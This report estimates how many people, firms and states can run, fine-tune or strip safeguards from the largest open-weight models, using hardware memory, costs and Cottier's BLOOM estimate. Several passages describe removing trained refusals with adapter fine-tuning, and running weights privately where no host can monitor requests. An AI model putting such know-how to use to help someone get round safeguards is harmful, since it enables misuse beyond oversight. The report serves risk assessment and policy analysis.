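# How many actors can run and modify the largest open-weight AI models

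## What open-weight models are and what it means to be able to use one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters on private servers and customers send in requests and get answers back. Meta helped popularise open-weight models by releasing its Llama models in 2023, and Chinese companies have since taken the approach furthest. The largest open-weight models now have more than two trillion parameters. Downloading one takes an internet connection and a lot of disk space. Running it, retraining it or removing its protections against misuse requires much greater resources, which far fewer people, firms and states have.

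### Weights, tokens and GPUs

A large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. During training, a program feeds text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

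A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model is called inference, or serving. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process, so a 750-word answer takes about a thousand rounds. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do much faster than ordinary processors because they perform huge numbers of these operations at once. Data centres usually install eight GPUs in a server, which is then called a node.

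All the models discussed below use a design called a mixture of experts, which splits most of the network into many parallel blocks (the experts). A small router chooses a few of them for each token. *Kimi K3*, the Beijing company Moonshot AI's card for its model of the same name, lists 896 experts, of which the router picks 16 per token. Another two always run. Each token therefore uses 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, under 4 percent. The 16 chosen experts can account for at most 50 billion of those (16/896 of the total), so more than half of the active parameters are in parts that every token passes through. Because the next token may need different experts, the machine has to store all of them. Roughly, total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires.

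Fine-tuning is further training that changes a released model's behaviour or abilities. One can adjust every weight, which at this scale takes a large cluster, or leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, known as a low-rank adapter (LoRA). An adapter represents the change to a block of weights as the product of two thin matrices, which together hold far fewer numbers than the block. For example, an 8,192 by 8,192 block holds 67 million numbers, while two matrices of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192 hold 262,144 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. The full model still has to be in memory while the adapter trains.

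Developers also add safeguards, which are training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harm. On a closed service, some of these safeguards run outside the model. When Moonshot tested rival models on its in-house coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, 10 of the 80 tasks triggered the "cyber guard" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Downloaded weights don't include outside filters like this. They do include any refusals the developer trained into the model, but whoever downloads the weights can try to remove those refusals with more training.

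An open-weight release can disclose less than an open-source one. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that an open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how its makers built it, while an open-weight release may not disclose the model's training data and history.

### The largest current releases

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights published | Licence |
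|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 License |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (as K3) | promised by 4 November 2026 | Moonshot's own |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | August 2026 | Alibaba's own |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 23 April 2026 | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | by 2 September 2026 | Z.ai's own, close to MIT |

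According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, so its active-parameter count should be the same as Kimi K3's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the same total of 2.8 trillion parameters. The DeepSeek figures come from *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a catalogue entry by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the active count for GLM-5.3 comes from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

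The Qwen row needs a caveat because the downloadable model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, is a reduced version of Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba sells as a hosted service. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the download in its model card as text-only and unable to skip its reasoning step. The hosted version accepts images and has built-in tools. It also handles a million tokens of context by default, while the download handles 262,144 by default and can be extended to about a million.

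The table is not a complete list. The French company Mistral released a one-trillion-parameter model in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). In July, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer MiniMax was planning an open model of 2.7 trillion parameters for as early as the third quarter. Size is also an unreliable guide to ability. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that its new V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, beats the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro on benchmarks. A count of who can run the largest models will therefore miss some people who can run something just as good.

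The licences differ more than the table shows. The MIT licence is a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the material, while Moonshot's licences have included further conditions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recalled that the licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 model required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Such terms matter to law-abiding companies, but they don't affect who is technically able to run or alter the files, and someone planning a crime would ignore them.

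### Five levels of ability

"Able to use" an open-weight model can mean anything from typing into a website to running a training cluster. Five levels cover the range.

1. Hosted access: using a copy that another organisation runs, and paying by the token.
2. Slow private running: running the downloaded weights on hardware one owns or rents, so that no model host handles the requests, but at fewer than ten tokens a second.
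3. Private running at useful speed: the same, at ten tokens a second or more for a single user.
4. Fine-tuning with adapters: changing how the full-size model behaves, which includes removing its safeguards.
5. Training that adds new abilities: enough further training that the model can do things the released version could not.

For anyone worried about misuse, the big step is from hosted access to private running of any kind. A host can read requests, refuse them, keep records and close accounts. Nobody stands in that position when the weights run on a private machine. (A firm that rents out GPUs may know who its customer is, but it does not ordinarily see the prompts.)

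The threshold of ten tokens a second is a convention. Ten tokens is about seven words, so text appears faster than most people read. That is fast enough for conversation but less suited to the long jobs these models are built for, because they write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Qwen recommends leaving room for up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning on hard tasks. A response that used all of it would take three days at one token a second and a little over seven hours at ten. It would take about 49 minutes at 90 tokens a second, the output speed that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives for Z.ai's model. A patient person with slow hardware can therefore get single answers from a giant model, but could hardly use it as an agent that tries something, looks at the result and tries again hundreds of times. A stricter threshold, such as 50 tokens a second, would move some actors out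 of the useful-speed count and into the one below it.

In a guide to serving a 2.4-trillion-parameter model on equipment it sells, NVIDIA states that deploying the model "requires data-center-scale accelerated compute". This is best read as describing fast commercial service to many users at once. A single user who accepts delays needs much less computing power.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of what the top level involves, since Moonshot started from the same K3 weights that everyone else can download. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Further training can evidently add a great deal to a finished model. But Moonshot had developed K3 itself, and it used its own training software and reinforcement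 learning across what it describes as hundreds of domains. An outsider with one narrow goal would need less than that, but Moonshot's result doesn't show how much less, which matters a lot for estimating how many actors could do this.

Fewer actors can do the work themselves at each successive level, but others can use the results, because people who fine-tune a model often publish what they made. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that Alibaba's models had more user-made variants this March than Google's and Meta's combined. If one skilled group strips the safeguards from a model and uploads the altered weights, everyone who can run the original can run the altered copy too. The number of actors who can use a model without safeguards may therefore be nearly as large as the number who can run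 it, even if few can remove the safeguards themselves.

### Who counts as an actor

An actor is a person, group, firm or state that can decide to do something with a model and can bring together the money, skill, access and time to do it. Analysts have to state how much of each they assume, and that combination is the capability threshold. A count of actors means little without a threshold, because the number who can fine-tune a model for a million dollars in a year differs from the number who can do it for a thousand dollars in a weekend.

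One actor can also contain others. A technology company with a thousand machine-learning engineers is one actor if the question is who owns enough GPUs, but it may be several dozen if the question is who could secretly use them for a night. The sensible rule is to count the smallest unit that could act without anyone else's agreement, so a company whose staff could do nothing without its approval counts once.

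Download counts are a poor measure of how many actors can use a model. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, put cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight language models at more than 10 billion, which exceeds the number of people alive. Automated systems inflate the count by fetching the same files repeatedly, while a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers. The totals also tend to be higher for models that are easy to run. noze's *GLM-5.3* recorded 94,403 downloads of the full model by 2 September, against 441,348 for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The page for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model has shown only 978 monthly downloads, though that count may cover only the model's first days. Some people who download these models have no machine that can load them, and many organisations with suitable machines have never downloaded them but could do so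 tomorrow.

The count includes everyone able to use a model, whether or not they would do harm with it. Suppose 50,000 actors could fine-tune a given model and one in 10,000 actors wanted to do serious harm with it. Multiplying gives five actors who are both able and willing, but this assumes that ability and intent are unrelated, which is doubtful. Five could be too high, because people with rare skills and expensive hardware mostly have careers to lose, or too low, because a determined group can hire or buy what it lacks. Analysts can use prices and hardware sales to help estimate how many actors are able, but they need separate evidence to estimate how many are willing, because those data reveal almost nothing about intent.

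### Why the count matters

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights it has released. In September, DeepSeek retired V4 Pro from its own service, giving customers four days' notice that from the 14th every request for it would go to V4.1-Flash instead. Anyone who had downloaded the V4 Pro weights can still run them. That would be true even if DeepSeek had retired the model because it discovered a dangerous ability in it.

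This means a developer has to make its safety decisions before release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, then published them. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. Constantin reported that a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the exploitation tasks, compared with 81 percent for the published version. The reduction is modest and probably achieved less than it seems to, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's own measurements. One developer's caution does little to limit what people can download if a competitor has already published a stronger model.

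People who argue about open weights tend to discuss their effects on everyone. Xinhua presents the Chinese releases as a way to bring advanced, affordable tools to poorer countries. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Both views depend on how many actors can use the models, and in what ways. Cheap access for poorer countries mostly requires hosted access, which a few dozen competing hosts could supply to the whole world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told Scientific American that opening the weights lets Moonshot draw on computing capacity that other companies have already built. Running a model privately at useful speed is necessary for confidentiality, for independence from a host that can switch models at four days' notice, and for sustained misuse that no host can see.

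The size of that group also affects what a government can do. Regulators could identify a few hundred capable organisations and talk to each of them. With a few hundred thousand, they would have to rely on measures that don't depend on knowing who has the model, such as better defences against the attacks it might assist.

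## How to estimate the number of capable actors

Nobody keeps a register of the people who can run a giant model. Analysts have to build the number up from things that somebody has counted, such as graduates or servers. The usual procedure is a chain of multiplications:

1. Choose a task, such as private running at useful speed, and a capability threshold for it.
2. Start from a population of known size.
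3. Estimate what share of that population meets the first condition, what share of those people meets the second, and so on. Multiply everything together.
4. Compare the product with evidence that played no part in producing it.

As a formula:

N = P × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

N is the number of capable actors, P is the starting population, and each s is the share of people who meet a condition among those who met all the earlier ones. With the shares defined this way, the formula is exact because it is the chain rule of probability applied to a head count, so any error in N comes from the estimates of P and the shares.

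*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often cyberattacks succeed in the same way, by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, given success at every earlier stage. They acknowledge that their model ignores correlation between stages and uses the same chances whatever the attacker's skill. Counting capable actors involves a similar problem. One survey may show how many people could spend $20,000, and another how many know machine learning, but few surveys show how many people meet both conditions.

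### Conditions that go together

People who can run large models tend to have well-paid jobs, so treating skill and money as unrelated underestimates how many people have both. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 500 (5 percent) have the skill to run a large model and 1,000 (10 percent) could pay for the hardware. If 60 percent of the skilled group could pay, 300 people have both. Multiplying 10,000 by 5 percent and by 10 percent gives only 50. The number can't exceed 500, the size of the smaller group.

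Correlation can also lower the count. Suppose 20 percent of the town has three months free, but only 5 percent of the 300 do, because most of them are busy with those well-paid jobs. That leaves 15 people. Treating all three conditions as unrelated would have given 10, which is close only because two large errors nearly cancelled.

Some conditions can be met in more than one way. For example, a person might get hardware by renting it or by using an employer's machines. For such alternatives, Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of success by at least one route as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the chances of success by each route. If 40 percent of skilled people could rent and 20 percent could use an employer's machines, the formula gives 52 percent. But if everyone who could use an employer's machines could also rent, the true figure is 40 percent. The formula ignores correlation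 between the routes, so it makes the count too high when that correlation is positive.

Long chains of conditions also tend to produce estimates that are too low, because cautious people avoid writing down high percentages. During the 2016 US presidential race, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, or under 2 percent overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same method gave him a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets had him at about 75. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, estimates that the market price implied something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. Each figure looks overconfident alone, but multiplying much lower ones would not reach the market's estimate.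 Likewise, a count with ten conditions at 80 percent each keeps only 11 percent of the starting population. If practically everyone who passed the earlier conditions has an internet connection, the share for internet access should be 100 percent, or the analyst should leave the condition out.

### Cottier's estimate for BLOOM

This kind of count for open-weight models began with Ben Cottier's *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy* (2022). Cottier asked how many people could independently run BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience research collaboration had released that July (BigScience, 2022). He used "independently" to mean running the model privately, on a rented or owned server.

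Cottier set the skill and time threshold at one computer science graduate from the top 1 percent, who had passed at least one course on language processing with deep learning and could spend three months full-time working out how to do it. Strong experience in machine learning seemed unnecessary because so much of the know-how was online. The arithmetic was:

2 million ÷ 335 million × 8 billion × 1% × 1% ≈ 4,800, rounded to 5,000

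The estimate starts with the 2 million computer science graduates in the US workforce. Scaling this by population to the whole world gives about 48 million graduates. The estimate then keeps the top 1 percent of them, and 1 percent of that group, based on guesses that 10 percent of the top graduates had studied machine learning and that 10 percent of those still remembered enough.

Cottier left cost out of the calculation because he thought it likely that any of the 5,000 could rent the hardware. BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes, so they fit on one node with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. At $10 an hour, a node cost $240 a day and could produce about 200 million tokens a day, or 150 million words, by working on many texts at once. Buying the same number of words from OpenAI's GPT-3 service would have cost $4,000.

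Cottier's 90 percent interval ran from 100 to 45,000 people. Case studies of GPT-3-like models had identified 73 infrastructure engineers, and it seemed implausible that fewer people than that could run BLOOM, so Cottier rounded up to 100 for the lower end. For the upper end, Cottier took the roughly 15,000 downloads shown on BLOOM's Hugging Face page for the month to 10 October 2022 and multiplied by three to cover three months. Cottier also noted that raising either of the 1 percent figures to 10 percent would give about 45,000.

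Cottier separately guessed that 10 to 1,000 people, or 0.2 to 20 percent of those able to, would actually learn to run BLOOM independently and then use it for something. Cottier expected most users to go through a hosted service.

Access can also be the condition that the fewest actors meet. Meta gave access to OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size, only to researchers who applied and had relevant publications. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (200 to 3,000) were eligible. Open weights remove this condition, so only skill, money and time limit the number of capable actors.

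### Testing the inputs

The number of US graduates is reliable. Data USA's *General Computer & Information Sciences* gives 2.32 million for 2022, and its *Computer and Information Sciences and Support Services* gives 2.58 million for 2024. Using the newer figure would raise the estimate only to about 6,200.

Extending US rates to the whole world is much shakier, and it accounts for 4,800 of the 5,000 people (the other 200 are in the US). The implied 48 million graduates are close to the 48.4 million software developers that SlashData's *Global Developer Population* counted worldwide in 2025. But JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* has only 20.8 million professional developers for that year, and 17.3 million for 2022. Neither company counts graduates, so the match with SlashData is weak support.

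Graduation figures give a more direct test. Perry's *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills* reports that US universities produced about 65,000 computer science graduates a year, compared with 417,000 in China, India and Russia combined. Those three countries have nearly nine times as many people as the US, so their rate per head was roughly 70 percent of the US rate, which requires only a small correction to the estimate.

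The bigger problem is that the top 1 percent are more skilled in some countries than in others. *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (Loyalka et al., 2019) reports that final-year students in the US scored 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations higher than those in the other three countries. This puts the average US student above about 80 percent of those tested elsewhere, according to the World Bank's *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?* (2019). If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the gap is 0.8 standard deviations, about 1 in 1,100 students in the other three countries reach the level that 1 in 100 US students reach. If everywhere outside the US resembled those three countries, Cottier's method would give a little under 500 people, though that assumption surely underestimates Europe and Japan.

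The bar was probably also too high to begin with. A commenter on Cottier's post reported running Galactica, a similar model with 120 billion parameters, in about five hours for $10, and called the estimate a serious underestimate. Five hours is about a hundredth of the assumed three months of full-time work. But this is one self-selected person, who may well have been unusually good at it, and others had more trouble. In *Bloom Setup*, a Hugging Face thread, one user reported spending almost a day downloading some 350 gigabytes, then following a published guide and watching the program hang at the same line every time. Another complained that the model was free but nobody knew how to set it up.

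The threshold was also falling while people debated it. In December 2022, five months after BLOOM's release, *A way to inference and fine-tune BLOOM-176B from Google Colab or locally* (borzunov, 2022) announced a working demonstration for people without a GPU cluster. The decentralised system spread the model over many people's machines, so someone with a web browser could use and even fine-tune BLOOM. This was not the same as running the model privately, because other people's hardware did part of the work.

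Lowering the bar from the top 1 percent to the top 10 percent raises the estimate to about 8,000, even after both corrections for geography. About 1 in 53 students in the other three countries would clear the American top-10-percent level. Cottier's estimate of 5,000 therefore looks reasonable for 2022, though partly because its overly strict bar offset its assumption that the rest of the world was more like America than it is. The share who knew enough machine learning is still a pure guess.

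An estimate should account for the share of actors who can afford the computing, rather than implicitly assume that all of them can. The $10 hourly price required a three-month commitment, so the minimum bill was about $22,000, not the $240 that 24 hours would cost at that rate. A full year would have cost nearly $90,000, which Cottier thought only tens to hundreds of individuals could afford. A commenter replied that many software engineers take home $190,000 or $300,000. The share who can pay depends on whether the task is an afternoon's experiment or a year of continuous use.

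Because the formula is a product, changing any input tenfold changes the answer tenfold. The inputs differ in how far they could plausibly move.

| Input | Cottier's value | Answer if ten times lower | Answer if ten times higher | Plausible movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computer science graduates | 2 million | 480 | 48,000 | About 15 percent up for 2022 |
| Scaling from the US to the world | 24 times | 480 | 48,000 | Down, perhaps a lot |
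| Share with enough general ability | 1% | 480 | 48,000 | Up tenfold or more |
| Share who know enough machine learning | 1% | 480 | 48,000 | Tenfold either way |
| Share who can pay | 100% (implied) | 480 | Impossible | Down, depending on the bill |

Raising both of the 1 percent figures to 10 percent gives 480,000. Treating that as part of the normal range would be too pessimistic, because two guesses are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction unless their errors share a cause. Suppose each guess is uncertain by a factor of ten either way and the errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined uncertainty is 10 to the power √2, or a factor of about 26. The range is then roughly 180 to 124,000. If the same bias, such as general caution, distorted both guesses, the factor could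 approach 100.

### Testing the bounds

An outside check is useful only if it limits the quantity being estimated. People who had worked on the infrastructure for such models could presumably run one, so the 73 engineers set a rough but very low minimum.

BLOOM's download count is not a ceiling on the number of people who could run it. Hugging Face counts every request for certain small files, by default a configuration file, as a download, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A program that checks that file without fetching the 329 gigabytes of weights therefore adds one to the total. The site also does not remove repeat downloads by the same user from these figures, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. Both facts suggest that far fewer than 45,000 people downloaded BLOOM. Even an exact number of downloaders would not be a ceiling because, as with the newer models, people who could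 run BLOOM may never have downloaded it.

Hugging Face sells large publishers access logs with a scrambled identifier for each user or internet address. A developer that bought them could estimate how many separate users had requested its weights, and from which countries. That would be a decent check on Cottier's estimate of 10 to 1,000, since nobody can run a model without obtaining a copy. An upper limit on the number of capable actors would have to come from something they all need, such as a machine with enough memory. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, used a similar multiplication to estimate how many people could assemble a dangerous virus, and his estimate also needs outside checks.

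### Describing the actor

Cottier's threshold is a strong graduate with three months and one rented node. Many AI companies are vaguer. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found terms such as "low-skilled actor" and "well-resourced", mostly undefined. Some policies described no actor at all. The startup Magic had one of the more precise policies, which considered someone at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. An analyst could try to count the people who fit that description, but can't count "well-resourced" actors without knowing how much money the term means.

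Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Operational infrastructure has four tiers, and each of the others has five. Technical sophistication, financial capacity and time horizon matter most for running a model.

| Tier | Technical sophistication | Financial capacity | Time horizon |
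|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic: prompts models through existing interfaces | Under $1,000 | Under 24 hours |
| 2 | Intermediate: deploys and controls a model | $1,000 to $50,000 | 1 day to 1 week |
| 3 | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | $50,000 to $1 million | 1 week to 1 month |
| 4 | Expert: changes the weights directly | $1 million to $10 million | 1 to 6 months |
| 5 | Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible | Over $10 million | Over 6 months |

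Cottier's graduate is in tier 2 for skill and tier 4 for time, and in tier 2 for money if the three-month rental applies. The commenter who ran Galactica was also in at least tier 2 for skill, but needed only tier 1 for money and time. The tiers make it easy to see that much of their disagreement was about how many hours the job takes.

The skill tiers adapt a standard vocabulary for describing hackers. Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme about $69 million. The time tiers draw on 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates and on how long hackers stayed inside networks before anyone noticed them. This approach makes sense for describing attackers,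 but counting capable actors requires knowing what people could spend, which may be far more than past attackers chose to.

The tiers are also coarse for this purpose. Someone with $1,500 and someone with $45,000 share a money tier, though only the second could have paid for three months of Cottier's node. Skill tier 4 covers everything from fine-tuning a finished model to training one from scratch, so it includes both people who can train a small adapter and people who can add substantial new abilities. Even Zhang finds the boundaries hard to apply. One worked example places a radicalised microbiology researcher in skill tier 2, though the researcher has little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer interfaces, which fits the definition of tier 1. The choice of tier determines whether the researcher counts as able to run a model privately.

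The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, and Zhang assesses each attribute separately. That is reasonable for describing one imagined attacker, but some combinations are far more common than others, and multiplying the share of people in each tier would repeat the error from the town of 10,000. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead uses bundles of attributes: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single node, professional teams able to retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model's developer. An analyst can count each bundle directly, for example by listing companies with suitable teams, without estimating how skill and money are correlated.

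Bundles miss unusual cases, such as a rich amateur who hires two engineers. Cottier's count also omits that person, because it includes only people who have the skill themselves. An estimate can include such people by adding those who could hire someone to run the model, then subtracting the overlap between the two groups. If 5,000 people could run a model themselves, 3,000 could pay someone else to do it, and 1,000 are in both groups, the total is 7,000. Hiring matters more for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters than it did for BLOOM, because fewer people can do the whole job alone.

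## The hardware needed to run the largest models

Hardware is the easiest condition to work out in such a count because it depends mostly on two properties of a machine. Memory capacity determines whether a model can run, and how fast the processors read that memory limits how many tokens they can produce per second. Kimi K3 is the main example below. The same figures should hold for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters.

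### Memory for the weights and the cache

The weights need this much memory:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at a nominal 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB). The actual download is 1.56 TB (1,560,936,091,448 bytes), according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Hyperstack.

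The chipmaker AMD (2026) published a breakdown of the file by type of weight, which accounts for the extra 160 gigabytes (GB). The experts that the router chooses from contain 2.72 trillion parameters and take up 1,446 GB, or 4.25 bits per parameter. Moonshot stores them in a format called MXFP4, which groups the numbers into blocks of 32. Each number takes 4 bits, enough to pick one of 16 values, and each block has one 8-bit scale that multiplies all its values. The scales add a quarter of a bit per parameter, or 85 GB in total. Moonshot left the other 57 billion parameters at 16 bits, which adds another 86 GB compared with storing them at 4 bits. These include the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and the experts that always run.

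The memory a model needs depends as much on the number of bits used to store each parameter as on the number of parameters. NVIDIA first served Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model at 8 bits per parameter, which takes about 2.4 TB, far more than K3 needs even though K3 has more parameters.

The software also needs memory for a cache. For every token in the context so far, it saves some intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time the model produces another token. In a conventional model every layer adds to this cache:

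bytes = tokens × layers × numbers saved per layer × bytes per number

Only 24 of K3's 93 layers cache data for every token, and each stores 576 numbers per token. At one byte per number, a full context of 1,048,576 tokens takes 14.5 GB. The other 69 layers keep running summaries of fixed size, which take less than half a gigabyte in total. The whole cache is tiny compared with the weights, but each simultaneous conversation needs its own, and AMD's set-up puts a complete copy of it on each of eight GPUs. One conversation of a million tokens therefore uses 116 GB across the node.

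### Which machines can hold Kimi K3

Several companies that rent out GPUs tell customers that one node isn't enough to run the model. Thunder Compute says the model needs far more memory than any single node has. Yotta Labs (2026) reasons that eight GPUs with 192 GB each have about 1.5 TB in total, which leaves no memory for the cache. That is correct for NVIDIA's B200, but newer GPUs have more memory.

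| Machine | GPU memory | Can it hold K3 as released? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 NVIDIA H200 | 1.13 TB | No |
| 8 NVIDIA B200 | 1.54 TB | No, 25 GB short before any cache |
| 8 NVIDIA B300 | 2.30 TB | Yes |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 2.30 TB | Yes |
| 16 NVIDIA H200 | 2.26 TB | Yes |
| 32 NVIDIA H100 | 2.7 TB | Yes |

NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB of memory for its own version of the B300 node, the DGX B300, while the reseller Exxact (2025) lists 2.3 TB, from eight GPUs with 288 GB each. The two figures probably agree, because 2.3 trillion bytes is 2.1 terabytes if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes, as it often does in computing. The same conversion would explain why Exxact lists 1.4 TB for eight 192 GB GPUs. K3 fits in the B300 node but not in the B200 node under either definition.

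vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for serving models, describes the model as something that "can barely fit" in a DGX B300. The same post recommends eight B300s or eight MI355Xs as the easiest way to run it. Both statements are reasonable, since the weights fit but don't leave much room for the caches of many users. On AMD's node, each GPU needs 205 GB for weights and about 15 GB for a million-token conversation, out of 288 GB. AMD also ran a standard test of 1,319 school maths problems on that single node, with the context limited to about 16,000 tokens. The claim that no single node can hold K3 is therefore false.

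Older GPUs can also run K3, but only in certain numbers, because the software normally splits every layer evenly across them. Hyperstack explains that the number of GPUs must therefore divide both K3's 96 attention heads, which are parallel units inside the attention layers, and its internal width of 7,168. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 divide both. Twelve H200s would have 1.69 TB, which is nominally enough memory, but 12 doesn't divide 7,168, so the minimum is 16. For H100s, which have 80 GB each, the minimum is 32.

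Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in four nodes, and the server was ready eleven minutes after launch. The company reports that the full million-token context was intact. But according to the server's log, the cache had room for only 140,352 tokens, so a request near a million tokens would not have fitted.

Having enough memory also doesn't guarantee that the software will work. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a post on Moonshot's Hugging Face page, describes one person's attempt to run K3 on 16 H200s within days of its release. vLLM's recipe for K3 listed the H200 as verified, but a bug in the version of vLLM available at the time made the weights take 130 GB per GPU instead of about 98 GB, which left almost no room for a cache. A rival program, SGLang, took 103 GB and worked after two fixes to the set-up.

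### The minimum and the recommendation

Moonshot AI recommends far more hardware than these minimums. It wrote, "we recommend deploying Kimi K3 on supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators". Accelerators are GPUs or similar chips, and a supernode is a large group of chips joined by very fast links. Moonshot's stated reason was that such groups make inference more efficient. Some vendors present this recommendation as a requirement. For example, the hosting company GMI Cloud writes that running K3 oneself "requires 64 or more accelerators".

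The efficiency comes from the mixture-of-experts design. In each of K3's 92 expert layers, a token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to return before the next layer can start. This takes much longer over an ordinary network than over the links inside a supernode. In a bigger group, each GPU also stores fewer experts, which leaves more memory for caches. When many users' tokens arrive together, the GPU can read an expert once and apply it to several of them.

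A private user needs only the minimum hardware, and anything beyond it matters mainly to a business with many customers. NVIDIA reports more than 4,000 tokens a second per GPU for Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter model on a rack of 72 linked GPUs, or about 290,000 a second for the whole rack. That is enough for hundreds of users at 350 tokens a second each, the speed the rack can give a single user. vLLM's set-up page for K3 lists a minimum of eight GPUs and recommends several nodes for "real production traffic".

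快刀青衣 (2026) estimated in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that 64 accelerators would cost more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million at seven yuan to the dollar. They would draw almost 45 kilowatts, or 700 watts each, which is far more than a home supply can deliver in total. An H100 or H200 is rated at 700 watts, so 64 B300s would need more power and probably cost more.

Prices for smaller set-ups can be estimated from *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a July 2026 study by the Belgian research institute imec. imec spread the cost of buying hardware over five years and calculated that 28 minutes on one H200 costs $0.43. This implies a price of about $40,000 per H200, and the same calculation gives $360,000 for a node of eight B200s. At those rates, 16 H200s would cost about $640,000 and 16 B200s about $720,000. A B300 node has 50% more memory than a B200 node, so it would cost $540,000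 if prices rose in proportion to memory, which is only a guess. An actor who wants to own a machine that runs K3 at full quality can therefore expect to pay between $500,000 and $750,000, plus electricity and cooling. Renting avoids most of that initial cost.

### What limits the speed

To write one token for one user, the processors have to read every active parameter from memory. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a ceiling:

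tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processors can read from memory each second. To produce each token, they must read K3's 104 billion active parameters, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. A good server's ordinary memory typically delivers 500 GB a second, enough for at most about 10 tokens a second if the whole model fits in that memory. A fast disk that delivers 10 GB a second would allow at most about one token every five seconds.

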